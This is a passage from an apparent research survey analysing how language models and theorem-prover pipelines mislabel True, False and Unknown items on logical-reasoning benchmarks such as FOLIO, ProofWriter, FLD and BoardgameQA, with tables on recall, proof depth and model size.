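| Model | True items, published | False items, published | Unknown items, published | Determinate items, recalculated | Unknown items, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 54% | 55% | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66% | 65% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
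| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 92% | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 15% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 20% |

The published results for each label don't fit the published overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B got 78 items right, and 12 of those were True or False items, so the other 66 must have been Unknown items. But the results by label were calculated as if the test had only 62 Unknown items. The figures from Huang and colleagues imply that 69 of the 204 items are Unknown, and the recalculated columns use 69.

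The correction matters most for Phi-2. In the published figures, it was assigned Unknown about 18 points more often on Unknown items than on determinate ones, which would be evidence that it can tell them apart. After the correction, the gap is 4 points, well within the margin of error, and none of the other three models has a clear gap either. Qwen2.5-3B's 96% recall on Unknown therefore reflects little more than how often it answered no.

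The models also did poorly on items whose correct answer was True or False. In the published results, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 29% of the True items and 21% of the False items right. TinyLlama's answers were labeled True on 57.5% of True items, but also on 48.4% of False items and 50.0% of Unknown items, so they had little connection with the correct label.

The researcher's choice of threshold can change the number of Unknowns as much as the choice of model. With a minimum probability of 50% and a gap of 5 points, Phi-2's answer counted as Unknown on 42% of items. Raising the thresholds to 80% and 20 points increased that share to 86%. Phi-2 then gave far fewer definite answers, but 75% of them were correct, up from 49%. The wording of the answer options had a smaller effect. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no raised Phi-2's share of Unknowns from 58% to 64%, and asking for "Entailed"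 or "Refuted" raised it to 66%.

Mohammad and Hasan add the two yes probabilities to measure how willing a model is to commit itself, and they treat a total of 1 as ideal for every item. That is correct only for determinate items, where exactly one answer should be yes. On Unknown items both answers should be no, so the ideal total is 0 and a low total is not a fault. Because 69 of the test's items are Unknown, a perfect model's total would average about 0.66.

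### Changing the notation

Changing the notation can change how many errors a model makes on each label without much effect on its overall accuracy. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 64.2% on FOLIO with English sentences, 64.0% with formulas and 65.2% with both. Those scores don't show whether the balance between True, False and Unknown changed.

*Are you Talking Logic to Me?* trained two sizes of Flan-T5 on 800 items and tested them on 203, 69 of which had the answer Unknown. It compared English with several formal notations, including CLIF, which replaces logical symbols with words. In CLIF, the rule that anyone with flu has influenza becomes "forall x (has(x, flu) implies has(x, influenza))".

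English with CLIF gave the best overall F1 for the small model, and English alone gave the best for the large one. The notations had different effects on each label:

- **True:** CLIF alone had the lowest accuracy in both sizes. Adding CLIF to English helped the small model but not the large one.
- **False:** Accuracy with CLIF alone rose the most between the small and the large model. In the large model, CLIF alone did better than both English alone and the combination.
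- **Unknown:** The combination did best in both sizes, although the researchers also describe it as tied with English in the large model.

The large model's errors suggest that CLIF makes it answer False more readily. The model was more likely to answer False to an Unknown item with CLIF, alone or combined with English, than with English alone. When the combination led to a mistake on a True item, the model also answered False more often than Unknown.

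The researchers describe the combination as more conservative and suggest that it could make models more likely to answer Unknown. The shift towards False is a reason to doubt this, since answering False to an Unknown item wrongly treats the statement as refuted. With only 69 Unknown items, small differences between notations could also be due to chance.

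## What happens to each label when a theorem prover gives the verdict?

Models that only translate the problem into formulas and leave the verdict to a theorem prover mislabel very few Unknown items, but they label many True and False items Unknown. In a 2023 comparison on FOLIO, GPT-4 was about equally accurate with and without a prover. With the prover, about 42 of its 50 errors were True or False items labeled Unknown, mostly because the translation lost information. When it reasoned in English, it made 45 errors, of which about 25 were True or False items labeled Unknown and 16 were Unknown items labeled True or False.

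### How the method works

Olausson and colleagues call their method LINC, short for Logical Inference via Neurosymbolic Computation. "Neurosymbolic" means that it combines a neural network with a program that follows fixed rules. It works as follows:

1. The language model translates each premise and the conclusion into first-order logic. Its prompt includes eight solved examples from FOLIO's training set.
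2. A theorem prover called Prover9 searches for a proof of the conclusion. If it finds one, the answer is True.
3. Otherwise, Prover9 searches for a proof of the negated conclusion. If it finds one, the answer is False.
4. If both searches fail, the answer is Unknown.
5. The whole process runs ten times, and the most common answer wins.

The model does no deduction, so a wrong answer usually means that its formulas were wrong. Olausson and colleagues traced all of LINC's errors to the translation step.

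### How a True item becomes Unknown

One FOLIO item has the conclusion "Harry is smarter than before", and the correct label is True. GPT-4 translated the premises like this:

| Premise, in short | GPT-4's formula |
|---|---|
| Books contain knowledge. | Book(x) → Contains(x, Knowledge) |
| A person who reads a book gains knowledge. | Person(x) and Reads(x, y) and Book(y) → Gains(x, Knowledge) |
| A person who gains knowledge gets smarter. | Gains(x, Knowledge) → Smarter(x) |
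| Harry read the book *Walden*. | Reads(Harry, Walden) |

The second rule applies only if x is a person and y is a book. The formulas leave out that Harry is a person, which is only implied in the English text, and that *Walden* is a book, which is explicit there. Prover9 therefore can't apply the rule. It also can't prove that Harry is not smarter, so it returns Unknown. With the two missing facts added, Prover9 could prove in two steps that Harry gains knowledge and is therefore smarter.

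The user gets no warning that something went wrong, because every formula is well formed and Unknown is the right answer to the problem the prover received.

Inconsistent or overly specific names have the same effect. GPT-4 described Heinrich Schmidt, a Nazi German politician, with the properties "GermanPolitician" and "Nazi", so Prover9 could not conclude that he was German. GPT-3.5 wrote "FourSides" in one formula and "FourSided" in the next, which broke the proof that squares are shapes. False items can fail this way too. GPT-3.5 left out the fact that Tom's license plate is a license plate, so Prover9 could not refute the claim that the plate came from Istanbul.

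These errors go in one direction because, in first-order logic, removing a premise never makes anything new provable. Lost premises can therefore turn True or False into Unknown, but not the reverse. A prover can get an Unknown wrong only if the translation adds something the premises don't state or changes the conclusion.

A model translating "either … or" into logic can add information or lose it. FOLIO's formula for "a person either studies or teaches" allows a person to do both. A model that translates it as "one but not both" adds information, and the prover can then conclude that anyone who studies doesn't teach. A model loses information if it allows both when FOLIO's formula allows only one. Olausson and colleagues found that models translate the phrase inconsistently, as do FOLIO's formulas, but that GPT-4's translations rarely add false information overall.

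### GPT-4 with and without the prover

Olausson and colleagues removed 22 items with faulty formulas or labels from FOLIO's validation set and compared chain-of-thought with LINC on the remaining 182. GPT-4 attempted each item ten times with each method. It scored 75.3% with chain-of-thought and 72.5% with LINC, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The paper gives precision and recall for True and False combined. The figures for Unknown below are calculated from that precision and recall, the overall accuracy, and how often each method gave each answer. Because the published percentages are rounded, the counts could be off by one or two.

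| Measure | Chain-of-thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers: True | 32% | 24% |
| Share of answers: False | 27% | 17% |
| Share of answers: Unknown | 41% | 57% |
| Recall on True and False combined | 75% | 60% |
| Precision on True and False combined | 81% | 93% |
| Recall on Unknown (calculated) | 75% | 94% |
| Precision on Unknown (calculated) | 67% | 60% |
| False Unknowns (calculated) | 25 of 116 | 42 of 116 |
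| Missed Unknowns (calculated) | 16 of 66 | at most 4 of 66 |

The remaining 2% of LINC's results were errors with no label. LINC's True and False answers were wrong only about 5 times, compared with 20 for chain-of-thought. The prover's True and False answers are therefore much more reliable than its Unknown answers, 40% of which were wrong.

LINC and chain-of-thought were about equally good at telling Unknown items from the rest, but LINC answered Unknown more often. It gave that answer to 94% of the Unknown items (its recall) and 36% of the others, a difference of 58 points. Chain-of-thought gave it to 75% and 22%, a difference of 54 points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

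With chain-of-thought, GPT-4's recall on Unknown was about the same as on the other two labels combined. Karia and colleagues, by contrast, found that Unknown was clearly GPT-4o's weakest label. One possible reason for the difference is that Olausson and colleagues put solved examples of all three labels in the prompt. GPT-4 could still have had lower recall on Unknown than on True, because the combined figure doesn't separate True from False.

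### Different methods, different mistakes

The two methods mostly failed on different items. Only chain-of-thought was wrong on 24 items, only LINC on 29, and both on 21. Olausson and colleagues examined the 21 shared errors and judged that 16 came from ambiguous or incorrect items, which leaves five sound items that both methods got wrong.

One of the five is the Rose and Jerry item from an earlier section. With LINC, GPT-4's formulas left out the fact that Rose and Jerry are people, which the proof needs.

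At least one of the two methods was right on 161 of the 182 items, so a rule for choosing between their answers could score at most 88%. Accepting LINC's True and False answers and using chain-of-thought whenever LINC returns Unknown might improve on either method alone, but the paper does not test this.

Another comparison in the paper helps to show that the prover, not the use of formulas, changes the errors. In the Scratchpad method, the model writes formulas as in LINC but then chooses the label itself. For each pair of methods, the researchers took the items that at least one got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. Scratchpad, chain-of-thought and answering directly matched each other on 52% to 56% of these items, while LINC matched the other three on only 14% to 22%.

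The contrast is sharper for StarCoder+, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained largely on program code. It answered mostly True with chain-of-thought and mostly Unknown with LINC, which raised its accuracy from 41.8% to 56.0%. Always answering Unknown would have scored about 36%, only slightly below its chain-of-thought accuracy. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a model trained mainly on code may not have learned to reason well in ordinary text.

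### Syntax errors and voting

Prover9 rejects translations that break the rules of the notation. This happened in 38% of StarCoder+'s attempts, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. The most common mistake was using one symbol in two incompatible ways. For example, "Summer" is a property in one formula (a year has a summer) and a thing in another (students love summer).

A rejected translation produces no label, so LINC leaves it out of the vote. If all ten attempts fail, the item counts as wrong, whatever its correct label. Syntax errors therefore don't directly create false Unknowns, though they would if a researcher recorded every failure as Unknown.

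Voting helps most when failures are random. If failures were independent, GPT-4's failure rate of 13% would produce ten in a row on about one in 700 million items. But GPT-4 ended up with no label on about 2% of the items (three or four), so the model evidently repeats the same mistake on some items. On two neighboring items in the validation set, every attempt used a symbol inconsistently.

If six of ten translations omit a needed premise, LINC returns Unknown even though the prover found proofs from the other four, because it counts all votes equally. Since a missing premise can only prevent a proof, the four proofs may be better evidence than the six failures. A rule that accepted True or False with fewer votes should reduce incorrect Unknowns, but it would risk accepting a proof from a bad translation.

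More attempts did improve LINC's accuracy on FOLIO, especially for the weaker models, which made the most syntax errors. They did not improve chain-of-thought.

### The same pattern in newer models

Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, repeated the comparison with five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested a variant called NSCoT, in which the model writes a short explanation before each formula. These are the accuracies on FOLIO's 204 validation items:

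| Model | Chain-of-thought | LINC | NSCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 56.4% | 52.9% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% | 58.3% | 68.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.5% | 57.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.5% | 68.1% | 71.1% |

In the 2023 study, the prover helped the weaker models, but in this study all five models did better with chain-of-thought. With chain-of-thought, Gemma 3 12B scored 36 points higher than the larger StarCoder+, but with LINC it scored only about 1 point higher. Most of the progress was therefore in reasoning in English rather than in translating it into formulas, although the two studies used slightly different sets of items.

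Bansal and colleagues analyzed Qwen2.5 7B's errors by label. The model answered Unknown too rarely when it used chain-of-thought or answered directly. Unknown answers were more common with LINC and NSCoT, and some were wrong because the formulas contained separate names for overlapping ideas, such as "CuteDog" and "Dog".

Prover9 rejected 341 of Qwen's 2,040 LINC translations (17%). In preliminary tests, Bansal and colleagues sent the error messages back to the model and let it try again up to three times. More of the formulas then ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning and produced wrong answers with no error message.

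A prover does protect against errors caused by implausible content. The researchers also tested 81 items in two versions, one with the original nouns and one with implausible nouns but the same logic. When Qwen2.5 7B answered directly, about 20% of its answers changed from True to False in the implausible version. With LINC, its results hardly changed. Across the five models, the implausible nouns lowered accuracy by 11 to 41 points for direct answers and by less than 5 points for LINC. Prover9 treats names as arbitrary symbols, so plausibility can affect the answer only through the model's translation of the text into logic.

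### What a two-way score can show

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* compares models' direct answers with answers obtained through another kind of translation. The models write programs in SMT-LIB, a standard language for automatic solvers, and the solver Z3 runs them. The paper reports only true and false positives and negatives and does not explain what happened to the Unknown items.

For FOLIO, the totals suggest that the researchers left out the Unknown items. The runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash cover 70 positive and 42 negative items, so 62.5% are positive, with a margin of error of about 9 points. This is consistent with FOLIO's training set, where 57% of the items labeled True or False are True. If Unknown items had counted as negative, only about 39% would be positive. Counting them as positive would give 71%, which is barely within the margin, and would be an odd choice.

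The ProofWriter totals are not enough to answer the question. There are about 250 items of each kind, but the researchers could have chosen equal numbers or used the closed-world version, which has no Unknown label.

Either way, the results can show only how translation affects the other two labels, if positive means True and negative means False. These are the FOLIO results:

| Model | True items correct, direct | True items correct, Z3 | False items correct, direct | False items correct, Z3 |
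|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 61 of 65 | 20 of 67 | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 of 52 | 57 of 62 | 34 of 38 | 5 of 42 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60 of 66 | 35 of 66 | 39 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64 of 70 | 63 of 70 | 37 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 66 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 35 of 42 | 12 of 42 |

Information lost during translation into formulas could explain the collapse on False items for DeepSeek-V3 and the two Gemini models. Z3 checks whether a set of formulas is satisfiable, meaning that they can all be true together. In the paper's setup, the formulas for a False statement should be unsatisfiable. If the translation loses a premise, the contradiction may disappear, and the statement then counts as True. With three labels and a second check on the negated statement, many of these items might have been wrongly labelled Unknown instead of True.

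Lost premises don't explain why o3-mini got most of the True items wrong, because losing a premise can't create a contradiction. The model may have added or distorted information, or written programs that tested the negated statement instead.

On ProofWriter, whose short template sentences are easier to translate, Z3 raised o3-mini's accuracy from 89% to 94% and reduced both kinds of error. GPT-4 with LINC had reached 98% in 2023, with all three labels. But simple sentences don't guarantee a good translation. With Z3, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and it got only 83 of the 250 positive items right.

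## How do the errors change as proofs get longer, on ProofWriter and elsewhere?

When the correct answer is True or False, models answer Unknown more often as proofs get longer. The clearest evidence comes from FLD, where each extra proof step raises the rate of these errors by an estimated 3 percentage points. A likely reason is that models stop searching before they have found the whole proof.

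The effect of proof length is harder to determine for items whose correct answer is Unknown, because they have no proof to measure. On BoardgameQA, a benchmark with conflicting rules, one model's recall on Unknown fell from about 80% to less than 1% when the depth rose from one step to two, even though stopping early should not cause errors on these items.

### How ProofWriter's items are made

The program behind ProofWriter generates a small set of facts and rules in a logical language and turns them into English with templates. One example from Tafjord and colleagues asks whether Charlie is quiet. The proof has three steps:

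1. Charlie is blue, and blue people are kind, so Charlie is kind.
2. Kind people are young, so Charlie is young.
3. Charlie is big, and people who are big and young are quiet, so Charlie is quiet.

The proof depth is therefore 3. A statement that appears among the facts has depth 0.

A program can label the statements by listing everything that follows from the facts and rules, as described in the first section.

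The same example shows how an Unknown arises. Erin is young, and under another rule, anyone who is young and not kind is big. If Erin were big, she would be quiet. But these sentences don't establish that she is not kind, so "Erin is quiet" is Unknown. Under the closed-world assumption it would be True, because Erin would count as not kind.

Many of ProofWriter's Unknown items are nearly provable. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to take an Unknown statement and name a single missing fact, other than the statement itself, that would make it true. Their test had 7,181 Unknown statements, and the published counts imply that about 70% had at least one such fact. For example, "Dave is rough" becomes provable if Dave is young, because young people are smart and smart people are rough. ProofWriter's Unknown items are therefore a harder test than JustLogic's, where the premises almost never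 mention the statement.

ProofWriter comes in five parts, D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, with about 100,000 questions each. The number in each name is the maximum proof depth in that part. The D5 test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and about 8,000 with no proof, so only about one question in ten needs a five-step proof. A "depth 5" score in a later paper may therefore cover all of D5 rather than just the five-step questions.

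### What depth does an Unknown item have?

Tafjord and colleagues mostly don't assign a depth to items without a proof, and put them in a separate row marked "N/A". But for one comparison they kept the convention of RuleTaker, the earlier dataset ProofWriter builds on. RuleTaker gives such an item the depth of the deepest failed proof search. A search for a proof that Erin is quiet goes back through two rules before it fails, so the item would presumably have depth 2.

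That convention puts most of the items without a proof at low depths. The table uses the published totals for the original D5 test set and assumes that about 2,000 questions at each depth have a proof:

| Depth under the RuleTaker convention | All questions | Questions without a proof (estimated) | Share without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 4,300 | 68% |
| 1 | 4,434 | 2,400 | 55% |
| 2 | 2,915 | 900 | 31% |
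| 3 | 2,396 | 400 | 17% |
| 4 | 2,134 | 130 | 6% |
| 5 | 2,003 | almost none | about 0% |

The original test set follows the closed-world rule and has no Unknown label. If an open-world test had the same mix of questions with and without proofs at each depth, a model that always answered Unknown would score 68% at depth 0 and about 0% at depth 5. It would seem to get gradually worse at handling longer proofs, even though it never attempted any proofs.

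Olausson and colleagues tested models on 360 open-world items, with 20 True, 20 False and 20 Unknown items at each depth from 0 to 5. They define depth as the number of steps in the shortest proof, but Unknown items have no proof, so their depth must mean something else. Each point on the curves averages recall on True, False and Unknown items, and only the first two are clearly connected with proof length.

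### Fine-tuned models in 2020

The original ProofWriter results list "N/A" items in a separate row, which makes them more useful than a single curve. In the open-world version, the correct label for every item in that row is Unknown, so the row's accuracy is recall on Unknown. The other rows give recall on True and False combined.

Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, in two ways. One version wrote the answer and the whole proof at once. The other listed the consequences one at a time, and a program read the answer off the list. These are the percentages of correct answers on the open-world D5 test:

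| Proof depth | Whole proof at once, trained to depth 5 | Whole proof at once, trained to depth 3 | One step at a time, trained to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof (Unknown) | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 93.7 | 98.8 |

All three versions did very well, so the differences between them come from few items. When the training included proofs of every length in the test, nearly all the errors were on items where the correct answer was Unknown and the model chose True or False, which happened about 50 times. When the training included only proofs up to depth 3, recall on Unknown stayed the same, but the model got about 6% of the items that needed five-step proofs wrong. The table does not show whether it answered Unknown or the opposite label on those items.

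The step-by-step version is easier to interpret because if it stops producing consequences too soon, the statement is missing from its list and the program answers Unknown. Its recall on True and False fell slightly as proofs got deeper, while its recall on Unknown was 99.9%.

The pattern did not hold for T5-large, a smaller model with 770 million parameters. Trained to depth 3 and writing whole proofs, it got 98.9% of the five-step items right but 97.4% of the Unknown items.

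A model can answer correctly without producing a correct proof. An 11-billion-parameter model that wrote whole proofs, and was trained on proofs of up to three steps, answered 93.7% of the five-step items correctly, but only 35.1% of its proofs for those items were correct. Fine-tuned models can evidently use other clues to the label, so these results are a poor guide to how models behave when they have to find the proof.

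### Prompted models on ProofWriter

Models given only a few examples in the prompt did much worse on ProofWriter. In tests by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4 scored about 72% with chain-of-thought. It did better than chance at every depth, but its accuracy fell as proofs got longer. GPT-3.5 did better than chance at depth 0 and, with chain-of-thought, on some items at depth 1. At greater depths it was no better than guessing. Each depth has only 60 items, so the accuracy at any one depth has a margin of error of up to about 13 percentage points.

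GPT-3.5 was not necessarily guessing when it scored at chance level. With equal numbers of the three labels, a model that always answers Unknown also scores 33%. A model that recognizes every Unknown but never finds a long proof would get the same score as one that picks labels at random.

With the theorem prover, GPT-4's accuracy stayed close to 100% at every depth, and GPT-3.5's was almost as high. The prover handles long proofs reliably, so length can affect accuracy only through the translation. StarCoder+, the weakest of the three models, lost some accuracy at greater depths. Olausson and colleagues suggest that it had difficulty translating larger problems. A longer proof depends on more sentences, and mistranslating any one of them can prevent the prover from finding the proof.

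Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, provide results by label. They tested PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on 1,000 open-world ProofWriter items using three methods:

- **Chain-of-thought** writes out the reasoning from the facts to the conclusion.
- **Selection-Inference** repeatedly asks the model to pick some facts and rules and draw one new conclusion from them.
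- **LAMBADA** works backwards from the statement, asking what would have to be true for it to hold, until it reaches the facts.

Chain-of-thought, Selection-Inference and LAMBADA all tended to answer Unknown when the correct label was True or False, though LAMBADA did so least often. When LAMBADA answered True or False, it was usually right.

A researcher sets the maximum number of steps LAMBADA may go back, and the program returns Unknown if it reaches that limit without a result. When asked whether Eric is nice, it can therefore return Unknown with a limit of 0 and True with a limit of 3, even though the problem is the same.

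Selection-Inference often wasted its limited number of steps. Kazemi and colleagues examined items where a proof existed but the method had answered Unknown after drawing five conclusions. All five were different in only 29% of these cases, and in 7% the model had drawn the same conclusion five times. They also examined failures on PrOntoQA, another generated benchmark, and found that later conclusions were less likely than earlier ones to be part of the proof. Each new conclusion is added to the list of facts, so the model has more facts to choose from at each step.

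Proof length had less effect when researchers left out the Unknown items. Chain-of-thought then stayed fairly accurate on ProofWriter's longer proofs, though usually without finding a correct proof. Kazemi and colleagues checked 50 correct answers from the deepest part by hand, and only 28% had correct reasoning. In 48%, the model had invented a fact or rule, often one that led straight to the answer. The answer could also often be guessed from the wording, because statements containing "not" were mostly False and the rest mostly True. Including Unknown items makes that clue much less useful.

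Two other papers tested only items with proofs, but they assigned different answers when the model failed to finish a proof. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) kept only the ProofWriter items that come with a proof, because its method needed proofs for training and evaluation. The method defaults to Unknown if the model reaches the step limit. *Selection-Inference* (2022) also removed the Unknown items, but it labelled a statement False whenever none of the model's conclusions matched it.

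Some later papers brought back the Unknown label but did not report results by depth. *LeanReasoner* (2024) used the same 600 D5 items as an earlier method, Logic-LM, with equal numbers of True, False and Unknown. The method translates problems for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and counts an Unknown item as correct if the system can prove neither True nor False.

### Stopping early

These results suggest that a model searches for a proof of the statement or its negation and answers Unknown if it stops before finding one. Longer proofs would give it more chances to stop too early, which would explain why recall on True and False falls. Recall on Unknown can stay high because neither the statement nor its negation can be proved in those cases.

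The effect can be large even if a model rarely fails at any one step. Suppose that it finds each step of a proof with probability *q*, independently of the others, and answers Unknown whenever it misses one. For a proof with *d* steps, its recall is

*q*^*d*.

If it also gets every Unknown item right, its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of the three labels is

(2*q*^*d* + 1) / 3.

With *q* = 0.9, the results are:

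| Steps in the proof | Recall on True and False | False Unknowns, as a share of determinate items | Recall on Unknown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 100% | 93% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 100% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 100% | 73% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 100% | 57% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 100% | 41% |

This explanation would be less plausible if false Unknowns did not increase with proof length, or if models mostly confused True with False on long proofs instead of answering Unknown. It would also be less plausible if recall on Unknown fell as problems got longer, or if letting a model search for longer did not help it find long proofs.

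### False Unknowns on FLD

FLD is a good test because its proofs range from 1 to 20 steps. Ling and colleagues spread their 500 determinate items evenly over that range when they tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite with Unknown as an option.

All three models answered Unknown more often on items with more steps. The rank correlation between the number of steps and an Unknown answer was 0.30 for DeepSeek, 0.33 for GPT and 0.36 for Gemini, where 0 means no relationship. Each answer is either Unknown or not, which keeps the correlation low even when the trend is strong. The correlation for the three models together was 0.32. If the rate of Unknown answers rose in a straight line, that would mean an increase of about 2.8 percentage points per extra step, from about 24% at one step to 76% at 20.

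As expected, between 84% and 90% of each model's wrong answers to these items were Unknown, and only a few were the opposite label.

But giving up partway through long proofs can't fully explain the false Unknowns, because Ling and colleagues found that their rate could exceed 20% even on items with only one to three steps. If a model missed 24% of one-step proofs and was equally likely to fail at every further step, it would find almost no 20-step proofs, whereas the straight-line estimate is that the models avoid Unknown on about a quarter of them. A model would fit better if it answered Unknown on roughly a fifth of items regardless of length and, on the rest, had about a 6% chance of failing at each step.

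Ling and colleagues suggest instead that the model works out the answer but its last layers replace it with Unknown, more often on harder problems. They looked for this in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as it gave one-word answers. Offering Unknown as an option raised the probability of that word mainly in the last eight of the model's 33 layers. This shows where the preference for Unknown appears, but not that the model had already reached the right answer, which the researchers acknowledge they inferred indirectly.

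Proof length could help show whether a model that wrongly answered Unknown had found the answer and then replaced it, or had stopped searching. Ling and colleagues reran the questions that had received false Unknowns, this time without the Unknown option. If the model had found the answer, its accuracy should have stayed well above 50% even for long proofs. If it had stopped searching, its accuracy should have approached 50% as proofs got longer, unless it found other clues. But the paper doesn't break down these results by proof length.

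### Larger arguments on JustLogic

JustLogic measures proof size instead of proof depth. Proof size is the total number of argument forms, such as "if A then B; A; so B", in an argument. These forms don't have to make a single chain. Chen and colleagues found that in 58.8% of JustLogic's items, the longest chain is shorter than the proof size. Only 2.1% of the items with size 7 have a seven-step chain.

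Unknown items also have a proof size, but it is the size of an argument for some other conclusion. A larger size therefore means more irrelevant text to read rather than a longer proof to find.

Accuracy generally fell as proof size increased. It fell sharply for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, which did no better at sizes 4 and above than models without reasoning training. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, scoring 84% on sizes 6 and 7 compared with 88.8% on the whole test.

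Most of GPT-5.5's decline probably comes from false Unknowns, where it answers Unknown to an item that is True or False. Its 84% accuracy on the roughly 300 largest items means about 48 errors. In the entire test, the model missed only about 16 Unknown items and confused True with False at most twice, so at least 30 of the 48 errors are false Unknowns. If the missed Unknown items are spread evenly across sizes, GPT-5.5 answered Unknown to about 22% of the True and False items at sizes 6 and 7, compared with 12% at smaller sizes.

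These estimates agree with the FLD results, but JustLogic can't show whether longer problems make Unknown harder to recognize, because its Unknown items are easy to spot at any length.

### When longer problems make models miss Unknowns

Unknown items have a more meaningful depth in BoardgameQA. Each item describes a board game with facts, rules and an order of priority for rules that conflict. In one example, the frog has more money than the lion and the dog together, so one rule implies that it builds a power plant. A higher-priority rule would prevent this only if the frog attacks the cat's fields. Nothing shows that it does, so the statement that the frog builds the power plant is True.

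To make an Unknown item, the program starts with a proof and changes the facts, rules or priorities until neither True nor False follows. In this example, reducing the frog's money to $50 would make the answer Unknown. The depth of an Unknown item is therefore the depth of the original proof.

*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports confusion matrices at depths 1, 2 and 3. One of the models was PaLM 62B, adapted with prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of numbers placed before the question and leaves the model itself unchanged. The training data included written proofs.

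This model answered Unknown to 268 of the roughly 333 Unknown items at depth 1, but to only 2 at depth 2. It must have answered True or False to nearly all the others, though neither answer could be proved.

Early stopping would not cause these errors, because a model that gave up when it couldn't find a proof would have got these items right. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that when there are many possible routes, the model can't check them all, so it follows one that might lead to a proof. In their examples of failed reasoning, models sometimes changed the facts or rules to make a proof work.

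Each additional step in a proof gives a model another chance to make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a valid step and answer Unknown when the correct answer is True or False, or it can invent a step and answer True or False when the correct answer is Unknown. Both mistakes lower overall accuracy.

BoardgameQA may encourage invented proofs more than other tests do. Two thirds of its training items had a definite answer, and there is no natural way to write out a proof for the rest. Unlike ordinary first-order logic, its logic also allows a model to draw a definite conclusion from a failure to prove something. In the frog example, the proof depends on the absence of evidence that the frog attacks the fields. If such evidence existed but the model stopped searching before finding it, the model would answer True instead of Unknown.

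The result is too large to dismiss, but it comes from a 2022 model specially trained on an unusual task. A fairer test would give a model FLD proofs of 1 to 20 steps, each in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. If models stop early, they should answer Unknown more often on the complete versions as proofs get longer, and still answer it often on the incomplete ones. If they invent steps, they should answer Unknown less often on the incomplete versions as proofs get longer.

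### The missed Unknowns on FOLIO

FOLIO's proofs are short compared with FLD's, but length still seems to matter. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on items with reasoning depths of 4 to 7 than on those with depths of 0 to 3. Olausson and colleagues describe models that struggle to start a complex line of reasoning or get stuck partway through. When a model fails in these ways and answers Unknown, it could be because it stopped reasoning too early.

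It can't explain why most of the 2024 models had their lowest recall on Unknown. In the FOLIO results of Karia and colleagues, GPT-4o made 1,246 errors on the English problems:

| Error by GPT-4o | Number | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| True or False item answered Unknown | 278 | 22% |
| Unknown item answered False | 419 | 34% |
| Unknown item answered True | 246 | 20% |
| True item answered False | 125 | 10% |
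| False item answered True | 178 | 14% |

If a model that stops early always answers Unknown, early stopping accounts for at most 22% of GPT-4o's errors but could account for about 85% of GPT-5.5's errors on JustLogic, nearly all of which are false Unknowns.

The explanation accounts for more of the errors on FOLIO if a model that has found no proof sometimes answers False instead of Unknown, as GPT-4 did in the platypus example. Kazemi and colleagues saw the same shift in PaLM 540B with Selection-Inference, which answered False too often when the only options were True and False, and Unknown too often when that was also an option. Counting every wrong False answer as the result of an unfinished search would raise the limit for GPT-4o from 22% to 66%. That figure is surely too high, because a model can also reach False through a mistaken deduction.

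The remaining third of GPT-4o's errors are wrong True answers. A model that has found no proof has little reason to answer True, unless the conclusion is negated and the model assumes that anything the premises don't mention is false. In other cases, the model must have taken a wrong step or relied on something outside the premises. This can happen even in a short problem, as when GPT-4 wrongly concluded that Mike has an F1 visa by reading a single rule backwards.

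## How do the errors change with model size and training?

In every pair of models from the same release, the larger one was better at telling Unknown items from True and False ones. But larger models don't consistently answer Unknown more or less often than smaller ones. How often a model answers Unknown depends at least as much on the test and on how the company trained the model as on its size. In one experiment, the choice of reward during training determined whether a model's recall on a label stayed near 100% or fell almost to zero.

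Comparing models from different makers mixes the effects of size and training. Models from one release make a fairer comparison because they usually have similar training data and methods.

### Small and large models on FOLIO

The FOLIO tests by Karia and colleagues include three such pairs. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models, but GPT-4o-mini is presumably the smaller. These are the results for the English problems:

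| Model | Recall: True | Recall: False | Recall: Unknown | False Unknowns, as a share of determinate items | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76% | 48% | 19% | 8% | 12 points |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81% | 71% | 66% | 13% | 53 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 57% | 45% | 19% | 26 points |
| Llama-3-70B | 86% | 67% | 54% | 11% | 43 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 75% | 54% | 13% | 41 points |
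| GPT-4o | 86% | 79% | 59% | 8% | 51 points |

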